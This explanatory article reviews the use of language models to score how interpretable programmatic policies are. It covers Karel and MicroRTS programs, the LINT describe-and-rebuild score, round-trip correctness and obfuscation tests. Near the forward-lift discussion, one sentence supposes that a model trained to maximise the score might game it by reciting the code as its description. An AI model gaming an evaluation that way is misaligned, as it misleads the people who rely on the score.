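# Language models as judges of how interpretable a policy program is

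## Policy programs and the problem of testing whether people can read them

A policy is a rule that maps the situation an agent is in to the action it takes. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, the policy is usually a neural network, which turns sensor readings into an action using thousands or millions of numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. A policy program, or "programmatic policy", is a policy written as code. Researchers who build these programs have long called them interpretable, meaning that a person can work out from the program what the agent will do. But Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, observed that nobody had tested this systematically, and proposed using language models in place of human readers. Theirs is one of several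 ways to automate the test, and how far to trust any of them depends on what one wants to know about a reader.

### Two small languages

Most policy programs are written in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language made for one kind of task, with its own commands and tests. A search algorithm usually produces the programs by trying candidates and keeping those that earn the most reward. Using a small language reduces the number of candidates to try.

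Karel the Robot began as a tool for teaching people to program. The robot lives on a grid with walls and can do five things: step forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. It can also check whether the way ahead, to the left or to the right is clear, and whether there is a marker in its cell. The language adds "if", "while" and "repeat", and that is nearly all of it. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, a later preprint, give a program that a search algorithm found for the task of reaching a marker in a maze. Here it is with the commands spelled out in words (the original has `noMarkersPresent` for the test in line 1 and `turnRight` for the command in line 3):

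```
1  while there is no marker here:
2      if the cell to the right is free:
3          turn right
4      otherwise:
5          while the cell in front is blocked:
6              turn left
7      step forward
```

The robot repeats the following steps until its cell holds a marker (line 1). It checks whether the cell to its right is free (line 2) and, if so, turns to face it (line 3). If that cell is blocked (line 4), the robot turns left, a quarter turn at a time, until the cell in front of it is free (lines 5 and 6). Either way, it then takes one step (line 7) and goes back to line 1. The robot therefore follows the wall on its right, which is an old trick for getting through a maze. No single line states this trick, so the reader has to work it out from how the lines fit together.

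MicroRTS is a stripped-down real-time strategy game for two players. Workers gather resources and put up buildings, a Base trains more Workers, and a Barracks trains combat units. A Karel program runs once, from top to bottom, and controls the robot for the whole task. A MicroRTS program runs afresh at every time step and gives orders to the units. Here is a short one from the same preprint, again in words (line 2 of the original is `u.build(Barracks, Up, 1)`):

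```
1  for each unit u:
2      order u to build a Barracks (direction: up; number: one)
3      for each unit u:
4          order u to attack the closest enemy
```

Suppose the player has four Workers, a Base, and enough resources for a Barracks. Line 1 loops through the units in an order fixed by the language, with Workers first, so u is initially the first Worker. Line 2 orders that Worker to build one Barracks. Before the outer loop reaches the next unit, line 3 opens a second loop, and line 4 sends every unit that can fight and has no order yet, here the other three Workers, towards the closest enemy. The Base cannot attack, and the language skips any instruction that a unit cannot carry out. When the outer loop reaches the second Worker, line 2 has no effect, because a unit that already has an order keeps it. Moving the inner loop above line 2 would change the strategy, because all four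 Workers would attack and none would build.

An instruction in an earlier loop takes priority over later ones, including when they compete for resources. In a ten-line policy that Bashir and colleagues discuss, the instruction to train Workers is in the first inner loop to run, so it has first call on the player's resources. The instruction to build a Barracks comes later and takes effect only if enough resources are left. Someone who reads the ten lines as equally urgent instructions will get the strategy wrong. Although the program's words look plain, the rule that sets this priority is part of the language and isn't stated in the program.

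### Interpretable by example

The line of work that made policy programs popular starts with *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which Verma, Murali and colleagues trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for a short program that imitated it. Part of the appeal was verification. Using standard software for proving properties of programs, they showed that if the engine speed had barely changed over the last few readings, the acceleration command could not jump by 0.49 or more between one step and the next. As far as they knew, no tool then available could have checked their neural network in reasonable time. Such proofs need code that a machine can analyse, but that code can still be hard for a person to follow.

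Other reasons for wanting a readable policy do depend on a human reader. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, list three: people more easily trust what they can read, they can contest a bad decision by tracing the steps that led to it, and they can spot a fault before the program runs. People may also want to learn from a policy, for instance to pick up a game strategy, and they may want to repair it. Trivedi and colleagues tested repair by asking people with a basic grasp of programming to edit Karel programs that fell short on three tasks. Three edits raised the mean reward by 97.1%, and five raised it by 125%.

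That is evidence that people can do something useful with such code, and it came earlier than most. But it is thin, because the acknowledgements thank three people for taking part in the experiment, and reward after editing measures reading only indirectly. A person who understands the task can replace a bad section of code without understanding the rest.

Papers have mostly argued for interpretability by printing a program and inviting the reader to look. Verma and colleagues wrote that interpretability is "a qualitative metric, and cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments", and gave as an example the program that controls the car's acceleration. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale, and otherwise for 0.40. In both cases it computes the acceleration from the current gap between actual and target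 speed (multiplied by 3.97), the sum of recent gaps (multiplied by 0.01) and the latest change in engine speed (multiplied by 48.79). A control engineer will recognise this at once as a standard controller, but most other people will see only a set of constants, so the example shows that somebody can read the program without establishing who.

The habit continued in later work. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) describes the whole approach as putting policies into human-readable programs, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents the 2018 framework as a way to design interpretable and verifiable policies.

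There are good reasons to doubt that a policy is interpretable just because it is a program. Bashir and colleagues point out that a neural network can be treated as a program in a DSL whose commands add layers and nodes, yet nobody would call the result readable. Orfanos and Lelis's method translates a common type of neural network into an equivalent oblique decision tree, a nest of if-else statements whose conditions test weighted sums of the inputs. Bashir and colleagues, who include Lelis, later noted that calling such trees interpretable would, awkwardly, suggest that the networks are interpretable too. They allow that an expert might be able to interpret a small tree with few weights.

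A readable programming language doesn't guarantee a readable program, because the search algorithm optimizes for reward and not for readability. One Karel policy in the same preprint, for placing a marker in every cell of an eight-by-eight grid, includes an instruction to step forward ten times. A human programmer would be unlikely to write that instruction, and a reader has to work out whether it matters.

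### What a test on readers would measure

The obvious way to test whether people can read policy programs is to have them try, but few studies have done so, probably because of the cost. Bashir and colleagues contrast this with research on models that classify or predict, where studies with human readers are common. Participants in those studies need to understand the subject, such as medicine or credit. Participants in a study of policy programs also need to know how to program, and they will almost never have seen the DSL before. In Bashir and colleagues' own study, every participant had to read a tutorial on the game or robot and its language, then answer review questions, before seeing any policies.

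An easier approach is to compute readability from the code itself, by counting lines, loops or conditions. When two programs drove a lap in nearly the same time, the search algorithm used by Verma and colleagues kept the one with fewer "if" statements. The best evidence against relying on such counts comes from software engineering. For *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) asked 63 students and professional developers to read up to eight Java methods each from ten well-known systems, and collected 444 evaluations. They compared the results with 121 measures, most of which described the code, while the rest described its documentation and the reader's experience. No measure correlated more than weakly with how well people understood the code. Combining measures in a statistical model helped somewhat, but the best model was still wrong in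 a third of cases when predicting whether a reader had understood.

These were methods of roughly 30 to 70 lines that people had written for large systems, full of calls to outside libraries. Policy programs are shorter, come from a search algorithm and call no libraries, so the result carries over only by analogy. Bashir and colleagues add a small check nearer to home. A plain C program that sorts the letters of a string took 16 lines, while a winning entry in a contest for unreadable code did the job in four. For two MicroRTS policies they made the code harder to read by padding it with useless instructions, which took each from 11 lines to 23. So the harder version is the shorter one in the first case and the longer one in the second, and a line count cannot be right about both. (No reader rated the C programs. The authors took it for granted that contest winners are unreadable, which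 seems fair.)

The Java study also distinguished between what readers claimed to understand and what they actually understood. Participants first clicked a button to say whether they had understood a method. Those who said they had then answered three questions about it without being able to see the code. In about a fifth of all evaluations, the reader claimed to understand the method but got at least two of the three questions wrong. Scalabrino and colleagues call such code deceptive. They also found that understanding varied at least as much between readers as between methods, which is a reason to be wary of any score that rates a program without taking the reader into account.

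A test of whether people can read a policy program might measure three different things, and the maze program above shows how they differ. The first is perceived readability, as when a programmer glances at seven short lines of near-English and rates them five out of five. The second is description, as when a good reader, asked what the program does, replies that the robot follows the wall on its right until it finds a marker. The third is prediction, which researchers call simulatability when they measure how accurately a reader can foresee the output for a given input. Suppose the robot starts in the middle of a large empty room, with no wall near it and the marker in a far corner. The cell to its right is always free, so it keeps turning right and taking a step, and circles the same four cells forever. A reader who can describe the program well could easily miss this, while another might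 predict it by tracing the lines one at a time without noticing that the program is a wall-follower.

Each of the three has a counterpart among the tests that use a language model:

- In a direct rating, a model sees the code and a scale and gives a score, much as the programmer did at a glance. This corresponds to perceived readability.
- In a describe-and-rebuild test, of which the LINT score of Bashir and colleagues is the main example, one model describes the program in plain language and another rebuilds it from the description. This bears on what a reader can describe.
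- In a question test, a model sees only the text of the program and has to answer questions about its outputs, which makes it a test of prediction.

### Comparing a score with human judgment

To find out whether a model's score agrees with people, researchers often compare rankings, and the usual tool is the Spearman correlation. It runs from 1, when two rankings are identical, through 0, when they have nothing to do with each other, to -1, when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose that people and a model each rank five programs from most to least readable:

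| Program | People's rank | Model's rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | -1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | -1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. When there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)), where n is the number of programs. Here that gives 1 − 24/120, or 0.8, which is still high even though the model swapped two pairs of neighbours. If it had instead swapped A and E and ranked the rest correctly, the sum would be 32 and the correlation −0.6, because with so few programs one large error can make the correlation negative.

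The measure also ignores how much the programs differ in clarity. If people find A and B almost equally clear and E impossible to understand, swapping A and B lowers the model's score as much as swapping D and E. Its values also can't be compared directly with those of other rank correlations. Scalabrino and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs. For the table above, Kendall's tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6, while the Spearman correlation is 0.8.

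## Describing a program and rebuilding it from the description

Someone who understands a program should be able to explain it in plain words, well enough for another programmer to write one that does the same thing. The LINT score (for "LLM-based interpretability") applies this idea using language models in place of both people. One model, the explainer, reads a policy program and describes it. Another, the reconstructor, writes a new program from the description alone. The score measures how closely the new program behaves like the original. Bashir and colleagues call the plain-language step a "natural language bottleneck", and they assume that a policy is interpretable if its behavior is preserved through this step.

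### From program to score

The explainer's prompt contains the program, a description of the DSL and constraints on what the explainer may write. The DSL description consists of a grammar, which lists every form a program can take, and notes on what the commands do. For MicroRTS, it also covers the units and the rule that gives some instructions priority over others. GPT-4, which filled all the roles in Bashir and colleagues' experiments, therefore started with roughly what a human participant would learn from a tutorial.

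In the January 2024 version of the original paper, Bashir and colleagues list three constraints on the explainer. It must explain the program in natural language to someone who wants to learn about it, stay at a high level rather than go line by line (though it may mention numbers), and avoid programming jargon. The full prompts in the later preprint are stricter. For Karel, they forbid the words "nest" and "nested", and even phrases such as "enters into a cycle", which would reveal that the program has a loop.

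The constraints are needed because a description can be enough to rebuild a program even if nobody understands it. Suppose a neural network has four inputs, eight hidden units and two outputs, which gives it 58 weights and biases. An explainer could write "multiply the first reading by 0.31, then add the second multiplied by 1.2", and continue until it had listed all 58 numbers. The reconstructor would then rebuild the network exactly, and the network would get a perfect score. This description is in natural language and contains no jargon, so only the ban on line-by-line instructions rules it out.

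Bashir and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not always follow the prompt and occasionally wrote things like "after a nested for-loop". They therefore added a third role, the verifier, which reads each description before the reconstructor gets it. In the later preprint, the verifier answers one yes-or-no question, which is whether the description uses programming jargon or gives step-by-step or line-by-line instructions for rebuilding the program. If it does, the explainer writes new descriptions until one passes.

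The reconstructor then receives the approved description, the same account of the DSL, and some rules about format. It returns a program, and a behaviour metric compares that program with the original. Bashir and colleagues write the whole procedure as

LINT(Π, B) = (1/n) Σ B(π, L_r(L_e(π, G, C), G)), summed over every π in Π.

In the formula, π is a policy program, G is the DSL and C is the set of constraints. The explainer L_e takes all three and returns a description. The reconstructor L_r takes that description and G and returns a rebuilt program. The behaviour metric B takes the original and rebuilt programs and returns a number. Π is a set of n programs, and dividing the sum by n gives the average over the set. This average is useful for judging a search algorithm by the programs it tends to produce. For a single program, the score is the value of B.

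The formula doesn't include the verifier or the number of descriptions it rejects. If the explainer could describe a program only by listing its steps, the verifier might reject ten descriptions before mistakenly passing one, and the score wouldn't distinguish that program from one whose first description passed.

### Comparing what two policies do

Bashir and colleagues compare the behaviour of the two programs, using a total of four metrics across the two papers. Comparing the programs' text would be no use, since very different programs can do the same thing.

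| Metric | What it compares | Value for identical behaviour | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The share of states in which both policies choose the same action | 1 | Policies with different strategies may share most of their routine actions |
| Return | The average gap between the rewards the two policies earn from the same starting states | 0 | Policies can earn the same reward in different ways |
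| Outcome | The share of opponents against which both policies get the same result (win, draw or loss) | 1 | Very weak or very strong opponents give every policy the same result |
| Feature | The difference in how many units of each type the policies produce and how many resources they collect | 0 | Counting units leaves out what the units do |

The original paper used the action, outcome and feature metrics. The later preprint kept the action metric and added the return metric, which also works for a single robot with no opponent.

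To compute the action metric for MicroRTS, the experimenters have the original policy play matches against a set of opponents. At each step, they give the rebuilt policy the same state and check whether it would choose the same action. The match then continues with the original's action, so the comparison covers only states that the original reaches, not those that the rebuilt policy's mistakes would lead to. *LINT*, Bashir's master's thesis (2024), corrects for this by repeating the comparison with the two policies' roles swapped and averaging the results. If the policies agreed in 90% of the states that the original reaches but only 50% of those that the rebuilt policy reaches, the metric would be 0.7.

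A more serious weakness is that Workers spend much of a MicroRTS match gathering resources, and almost any policy will have them do this. In the original paper, Bashir and colleagues paired each of 20 policies with a different one drawn at random from the same 20, without any description or rebuilding. The pairs chose the same action in 73.3% of states. This is partly because one run of a search algorithm had produced all 20 for the same map, but even policies made for another map agreed with them 56.4% of the time. An action score of 0.8 in MicroRTS is therefore much less impressive than it sounds, because it is only a quarter of the way from a randomly chosen policy's 0.733 to a perfect match.

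Karel poses its own difficulty because its programs don't restart at every step. The robot's next action depends on both the cell it is in and the line the program has reached.

The return metric avoids comparing individual actions, but it can miss large differences in behavior. In a maze whose walls are all connected, a robot that follows the wall on its left and one that follows the wall on its right will both reach the marker. Both earn a reward of 1, so the gap between them is 0, even though they may take entirely different routes. The metric's scale also changes with the task. In a Karel task where the robot climbs a staircase to a marker, it earns 1 for success and −1 for leaving the stairs, so the gap can be as large as 2.

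For the outcome metric, Bashir and colleagues left out any opponent that won or lost every match against the policies under test. The feature metric has no similar fix, because an army that attacks and an army that stays at home can have the same number of soldiers. They argue that the metrics are more reliable together than any one alone, which seems right, but it leaves open what to conclude when the metrics disagree.

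### The best of five attempts or the average

A language model gives different answers to the same prompt, so a score from a single attempt at rebuilding a program is unreliable. Both papers use five attempts (k = 5). In the original paper, the explainer writes one description, the reconstructor writes five programs from it, and the final score is the best of the five programs' scores. In the later preprint, Bashir and colleagues compute the score five times and take the mean.

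Using the best of five attempts rather than their mean can change which program ranks as more interpretable. Suppose five attempts at rebuilding program X get action scores of 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, while program Y gets 0.7 every time. X ranks higher on the best attempt, with 1.0 against 0.7, but Y ranks higher on the mean, with 0.7 against 0.62.

Taking the best of the five reconstructions has some merit. If one program written from a description matches the original perfectly, the description probably contained the necessary information, and the other four may have failed because the reconstructor made mistakes. Bashir and colleagues also argue that there are so many possible programs that five attempts are very unlikely to produce the right one by chance.

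That argument works for blind guessing, but a vague description may narrow the possibilities to two, for example by leaving it unclear which of two loops an instruction belongs in. If the reconstructor picks one at random each time, the chance that at least one of five attempts is right is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Best-of-five would then hide the kind of ambiguity that troubles a human reader. The mean would expose it, but would also lower the program's score for every careless mistake the reconstructor makes. Scores from the two papers therefore aren't directly comparable.

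Relying on one description also makes the score depend more on chance. If the explainer happens to leave out a condition, all five rebuilt programs will lack it, and the original program may get a low score as a result.

### A maze program rebuilt

The later preprint includes an example using the maze program from the previous section, which follows the wall on its right. The explainer's description was roughly that Karel searches for a marker, trying right turns before left turns, and stops as soon as it reaches one. If the way to its right is clear, Karel turns right. Otherwise, it turns left until the way ahead is clear and then moves forward.

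From this the reconstructor wrote the following program, again with the commands spelled out in words:

```
1  while there is no marker here:
2      if the cell to the right is free:
3          turn right
4          step forward
5      otherwise:
6          if the cell in front is free:
7              step forward
8          otherwise:
9              turn left
```

When the cell to the right is free, both programs turn right and take a step. The original has a single "step forward" at the end, used in every case, while the rebuilt program has a separate one for this case.

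The programs look less alike when the cell to the right is blocked. The original has an inner loop that turns the robot left until the way ahead is free. The rebuilt program has no inner loop, so it turns the robot left once and returns to the top, where it checks for a marker and then checks the cell to the right again. That cell is the blocked one that was in front of the robot before the turn, so the program reaches "otherwise" again, and the robot steps forward if the way ahead is free or turns left again if it isn't. The robot acts exactly as it would under the original, and this attempt got a perfect 1.0 on the action metric and 0.0 on the return metric.

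The description summarizes little. It goes through the program in order, with a phrase for each test and command, and at nearly a hundred words it is longer than the program. It doesn't contain the word "wall". A perfect score therefore required only that one model translate seven lines of code into English and another translate the English back into code. Neither model had to identify the robot's behavior as following a wall, or predict that the robot would go round in circles in an empty room, as it also does with the rebuilt program.

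The maze program's action score averaged only 0.626 over repeated attempts because, according to Bashir and colleagues, the system didn't rebuild the program perfectly every time. The description mentions moving forward only after the left turns, so a reconstructor that took it literally might leave out the step after a right turn. The robot then couldn't take a side passage on its right. When it came to the opening, it would turn to face it but not step in. The cell to its right would now be the one it had just come from, which is free, so it would turn right again. If there were a wall on the other side of the corridor, the robot would then walk back the way it came.

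This is a guess at what might have gone wrong, but the average return of 0.570 does suggest that some failures were as bad as that. The task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the marker and 0 otherwise, so it looks as though more than half of the rebuilt programs never reached it. Bashir and colleagues nevertheless take these averages as evidence that the policy is interpretable. An average of 0.626 could come from two perfect attempts and three poor ones, or from five mediocre ones, and these would support different conclusions about the description.

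### What gets into the description, and what gets lost

The maze description stays within the rules, but it shows how similar a description of behaviour can be to a set of instructions. The verifier, which is also a language model, has to tell the two apart. Bashir and colleagues ran it once per description and report that every description it approved satisfied the constraints. They suggest running it several times and taking a vote if more certainty is needed. Bashir raises the objection that the verifier is needed because language models don't follow instructions reliably, so it can't be trusted to follow its own, and proposes adding more verifiers to check the first.

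Voting helps if the verifiers' errors are independent. If each verifier is wrong one time in ten, a majority of three would be wrong less than 3% of the time. But copies of the same model are likely to overlook the same things. For example, Bashir and colleagues print a description of a deliberately unreadable C program. The description is a numbered list of steps, one of which is to repeat step 2. It is debatable whether that counts as step-by-step instruction, and identical verifiers would probably all give the same answer.

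In MicroRTS, the prompts deliberately let the description convey some of the program's structure. The explainer's prompt tells it to translate loops into priorities: an instruction in an inner loop at the top of the program has the highest priority, one in a later inner loop comes next, and so on. The reconstructor receives the same list and is told to put the instructions with the highest priority in the innermost loops. "Highest priority" thus signals a nested loop to both models. The prompt also tells the explainer to write a description from which another language model can rewrite the program. Part of the score must come from how well this convention works, and a person reading the description wouldn't know the convention.

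Even so, the rebuilt code didn't match the original in the example that Bashir and colleagues print, the ten-line policy from the previous section that puts training Workers first. The description doesn't make that priority clear, and the rebuilt program loses it by moving the training instruction to the outer loop. The two policies still behaved identically by the paper's metrics. When the player trains Workers early in the match, nothing else can compete for the resources, because there is no Barracks yet to train soldiers and not enough money to build one. The two programs might well behave differently on a map where the player starts out richer, but a behaviour metric can only detect differences that matter in the states it samples.

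In the same example, the rebuilt program has correct details that the printed description omits. In this language, an instruction to train units includes the side of the building on which they should appear: up, down, left, right or towards the enemy. The description gives no side for Workers, Heavy units or Light units, yet the rebuilt program has the right one for all three. Random guessing would do this once in 125 tries on average. GPT-4 may tend to choose the same sides as the search algorithm, or the printed text may not be exactly what the reconstructor received. Bashir and colleagues discuss the loops in this example but not the directions, so the match remains unexplained.

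Numbers in a program cause problems whether or not the explainer includes them in the description. The MicroRTS prompt includes a request for them. The Karel prompt doesn't, and if "repeat five times" becomes "several times" in the description, the reconstructor has to guess. The racing-car controller of Verma and colleagues has three multipliers. If the explainer lists them, the reconstructor can copy them, and the program passes in the same way as the dictated neural network. If the explainer instead calls the program a standard controller that holds the engine at a target speed, a control engineer would be satisfied. But the reconstructor couldn't reproduce the car's behaviour without the numbers, so the better description would get the lower score.

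Bashir describes a related case among ordinary programs, which she scores by running the rebuilt program on test inputs. A reader may find a sorting program perfectly clear, but if a bug makes it fail every test, it scores 0. She considers that score wrong, but whether it is depends on whether readers are meant to recognise a program's purpose or its actual behaviour. Someone who says that a broken sorting program sorts is right only about its purpose. For a policy that controls a robot, the behaviour may matter more. Policies that come from a search algorithm also have no author whose intentions could guide a reader.

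### The same loop as a test of the model

Every failure so far could be the program's fault or the models', and the score alone doesn't show which. This becomes clear from a method that runs the same loop for the opposite purpose. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, wanted to compare language models at programming without paying people to write test problems. Their method takes a piece of existing code, has a model describe it, has the same model rewrite the code from the description, and checks whether the result still passes the tests that came with the original. If x is the code, y a description of it and x̂ a rebuilt version, then

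RTC(x) = the average of sim(x̂, x) over several descriptions y and several rebuilt versions x̂ of each.

Here sim is any measure of similarity, usually 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails. This is nearly the LINT formula, with sim in place of B. Bashir and colleagues keep the model fixed, vary the program, and read a low score as a sign of an unclear program, whereas Allamanis and colleagues compare different models on the same code and take a low score as a sign of a weak model.

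Their results depend heavily on the model. On HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems, they tested seven models of the time on the same functions. The weakest model completed the round trip for 8.3% of the functions and the strongest for 40.2%. The scores closely tracked the models' ordinary programming ability, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. If the scores were taken as a measure of the code's interpretability, the same functions would be almost five times as interpretable to the strongest model as to the weakest.

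Allamanis and colleagues also found some evidence that models partly agree on which code is easier. They ran two of Google's Gemini models, a small one and a larger one, on nearly 6,000 snippets from 58 open-source Python projects. The two models' rankings of the projects by score had a Spearman correlation of 0.76. So some of what makes code easy or hard is common to both models, but their rankings still differ on a fair number of projects, even though the models come from the same family. Each project's score is an average over about a hundred snippets, and rankings of single programs would presumably be less stable.

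A poor score can come from either the explainer or the reconstructor. If an explainer describes a program accurately four times in five, and a reconstructor gets accurate descriptions right four times in five, only 64% of attempts will succeed, even if the program isn't especially hard for either. The reconstructor may also get the logic right but the syntax wrong. Karel's original notation uses paired brackets with exact spacing, so a misplaced space can spoil a program, and much of the reconstructor's prompt consists of warnings about the brackets. One way to test whether the reconstructor is at fault would be to give it descriptions that a person has written and checked. If it still failed, the program would not be the cause.

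A model that reads its own descriptions may find them clearer than anyone else would. Using different models to describe and rebuild the program might guard against this, and Bashir leaves it for future work. Allamanis and colleagues decided against it because one model's descriptions may confuse another, and the score would then reflect the mismatch. The bias hardly matters for grading a model, but it is a concern for LINT because the description is supposed to stand for something a person could understand.

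An example from a Python library shows how much a snippet's score can depend on the wording of one description. The snippet removes the oldest item from a running count, but only when a list of recent items is full. Gemini Pro described it three times. One description gave the operations correctly but left out the condition that the list must be full, another included the condition, and the third was wrong. Only the description with the condition led to working code, so the snippet scored 1/3. It would have scored 1 under a best-of-three rule, and a single description could have scored 0 or 1 depending on which one was used. Allamanis and colleagues chose the example by hand, but they report that descriptions often miss an important part of the logic.

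They also limited descriptions to 128 characters, so that wordier models would have no advantage and each model had to compress what it had understood. Bashir and colleagues' prompts for policy programs set no such limit, and the maze description is several times longer than 128 characters. A limit would make it harder for a model to dictate a program line by line in its description. But it would also penalise long programs whose many parts are each easy to follow, so the right length isn't obvious.

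A model can also succeed without learning much from the description if it already knows the answer. One of the 58 projects, a collection of textbook algorithms written for teaching, did particularly well. Such code is probably clear, but the models had also seen the same algorithms many times in training. An explainer that recognises a famous algorithm in a tangled program can name it, and the reconstructor can then write a clean version from memory. This could happen with the maze program, because wall-following is well known, although the printed description doesn't use the term. Bashir adds that a model trained after October 2023, when the LINT work first appeared online, might have seen the test programs along with their descriptions, a risk that now applies to any recent model.

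Allamanis and colleagues have a partial remedy, which they call the forward lift. They run the second half of the loop again with an uninformative description, such as "TODO: Implement", and subtract the result:

lift = score with the real description − score with the uninformative one.

A positive lift means the description helped, while a lift near zero means it added nothing, either because it was uninformative or because the code was easy to guess. One of the small Gemini models scored 18.9% on HumanEval with a lift of only 3.7 percentage points, so most of its success needed no description. Even without one, the model was still given the first line of each function, and a name like "is_palindrome" largely indicates what the function should do.

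In the original LINT paper, Bashir and colleagues ran a similar check by asking GPT-4 to write a good MicroRTS program for the map without any description of the original, and keeping the best of five attempts. These programs chose the same action as the originals in only 34.3% of states, so the descriptions clearly helped. But this figure is an average over 20 policies, and they reported it beside the LINT score without subtracting it. Calculating a lift for each program would separate the policies that GPT-4 could have guessed from the ones it had to be told about. It wouldn't catch a description that dictates the program, because that would also produce a large lift. Allamanis and colleagues note that a model could get a perfect score by reciting the code as its own description. They think ordinary models are unlikely to do this, but one trained to maximise the score might learn to.

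## How the describe-and-rebuild score fared against obfuscated programs and human readers

A LINT score measures how well GPT-4 can rebuild a program from GPT-4's own description of it. To test whether the score is related to how easily people can read the program, Bashir and colleagues deliberately made programs harder to read and checked that the scores fell. They did this in the original paper and again in the later preprint, for which they also recruited 93 people to judge a total of nine policy programs.

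### Contest winners in C

In the first test, Bashir and colleagues chose ten small problems, including computing a factorial, listing the first 100 prime numbers, sorting, and playing tic-tac-toe. For each problem, they compared a plain C program with a winning entry from the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, in which programmers compete to write working code that is very hard to follow. The score was the share of test inputs for which the rebuilt program gave the right output. The plain programs all scored 1.0, while the contest entries all scored 0.0, even though the researchers took the best of five attempts at each entry.

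One of the contest entries prints every selection from a list of items except the complete list. It tracks the selection by flipping one bit in an item's first letter, which makes the letter's numerical code negative, and prints the items whose code is still positive. In GPT-4's description, the program switches items from "normal" to "greater than normal" and displays the ones that are greater than normal. Bashir and colleagues comment that the phrase "greater than normal" is unclear. The description is also backwards, because the program displays the items it has not switched. A programmer who followed it could print the complete list, the one selection the program should omit.

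The result is clear-cut, but a cruder measure might have produced the same result, since the obfuscated programs were contest winners, which are about as hard to read as code gets. Bashir acknowledges that the set has no lightly obfuscated programs, whose rebuilt versions might pass some tests and fail others. The plain programs were also unusually easy, because GPT-4's training data must have included many factorial and sorting programs.

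The contest winners are online too, so GPT-4 may also have seen them. Prior exposure should have raised their scores, because an explainer that recognised an entry could have named the problem it solves. Every entry scored 0, so prior exposure can have distorted the comparison only by making the plain programs look clearer than they are.

### Policies padded with useless code

For policies, the researchers wanted several degrees of difficulty, so they padded the programs with code that has no effect, a standard obfuscation technique. Here is the maze program from the first section with the heavier of two levels of padding that Bashir and colleagues used in the preprint, again with the commands in words:

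```
1   while there is no marker here:
2       if the cell to the right is free:
3           while there is a marker here:
4               put down a marker
5           turn right
6       otherwise:
7           while the cell in front is blocked:
8               if the cell to the right is free:
9                   turn right
10              turn left
11      step forward
```

Line 4 would make the robot put down markers forever, but it never runs because the check in line 1 has already ruled out a marker. Line 9 never runs either, though this is harder to see. The robot only enters this branch if the cell to its right is blocked, so that cell is blocked when it first reaches line 8. After each left turn, the cell to its right is the blocked one that used to be in front. A reader who works out both points can recover the original program. Otherwise, the reader may think that the robot sometimes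 turns right in a dead end.

The padding for MicroRTS mostly consists of orders that a unit can't carry out, such as telling a Worker to train soldiers, which only a Barracks can do.

In the original paper, Bashir and colleagues padded 20 synthesised policies and ten that people had written in Java. They took the 20 at even intervals from a sequence of about 1,000 policies produced by a search, because neighbours in the sequence tend to be alike. The table also gives two comparisons for the synthesised set that involve no description or rebuilding. One is the random pairing from the previous section. The other pairs each policy with whichever of the other 19 trained the most similar numbers of units and collected the most similar amount of resources.

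| Policies | What the original is compared with | Action (1 is identical) | Outcome (1 is identical) | Feature (0 is identical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised | Rebuilt, no padding | 0.945 | 0.840 | 0.133 |
| Synthesised | Rebuilt, 10 useless lines | 0.866 | 0.705 | 0.272 |
| Synthesised | Rebuilt, 23 useless lines | 0.732 | 0.490 | 0.418 |
| Synthesised | Another policy, at random | 0.733 | 0.615 | 0.418 |
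| Synthesised | The most similar other policy | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.189 |
| Human-written | Rebuilt, no padding | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Human-written | Rebuilt, 38 useless lines | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Human-written | Rebuilt, 71 useless lines | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

Every metric gets worse with each step, in both sets, as Bashir and colleagues had predicted. But the synthesised policies fall a long way. With 23 useless lines, the rebuilt program was no closer to the original than a random policy from the same search, and it matched the original's results against fewer opponents. The descriptions still conveyed something, since GPT-4 did far worse without any, but they no longer conveyed what set one policy apart from the others. Even with ten useless lines, the rebuilt program did worse on two of the three metrics than the most similar other policy. (That comparison has an advantage on the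 feature metric, because the researchers chose the policy by those very features.)

Adding 71 lines of padding lowered the Java policies' scores on the action metric by 0.13, while adding only 23 lines lowered the synthesised policies' scores by 0.21. Bashir and colleagues included the Java policies on the premise that code people write for other people is already readable, and the policies' high scores are consistent with that. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 was trained on far more Java than MicroRTS code, and it may have seen these ten policies in training because they came from a public GitHub collection. The padding may also have been a smaller share of each Java program.

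For the preprint, Bashir and colleagues repeated the test with a new random sample of 20 MicroRTS policies and one policy for each of five Karel tasks. This time they averaged the scores across attempts instead of taking the best.

| Game | Metric | No padding | Light padding | Heavy padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroRTS | Action (1 is identical) | 0.721 | 0.646 | 0.578 |
| MicroRTS | Return gap (0 is identical) | 0.880 | 0.951 | 1.031 |
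| Karel | Action (1 is identical) | 0.327 | 0.182 | 0.088 |
| Karel | Return gap (0 is identical) | 0.750 | 1.026 | 1.071 |

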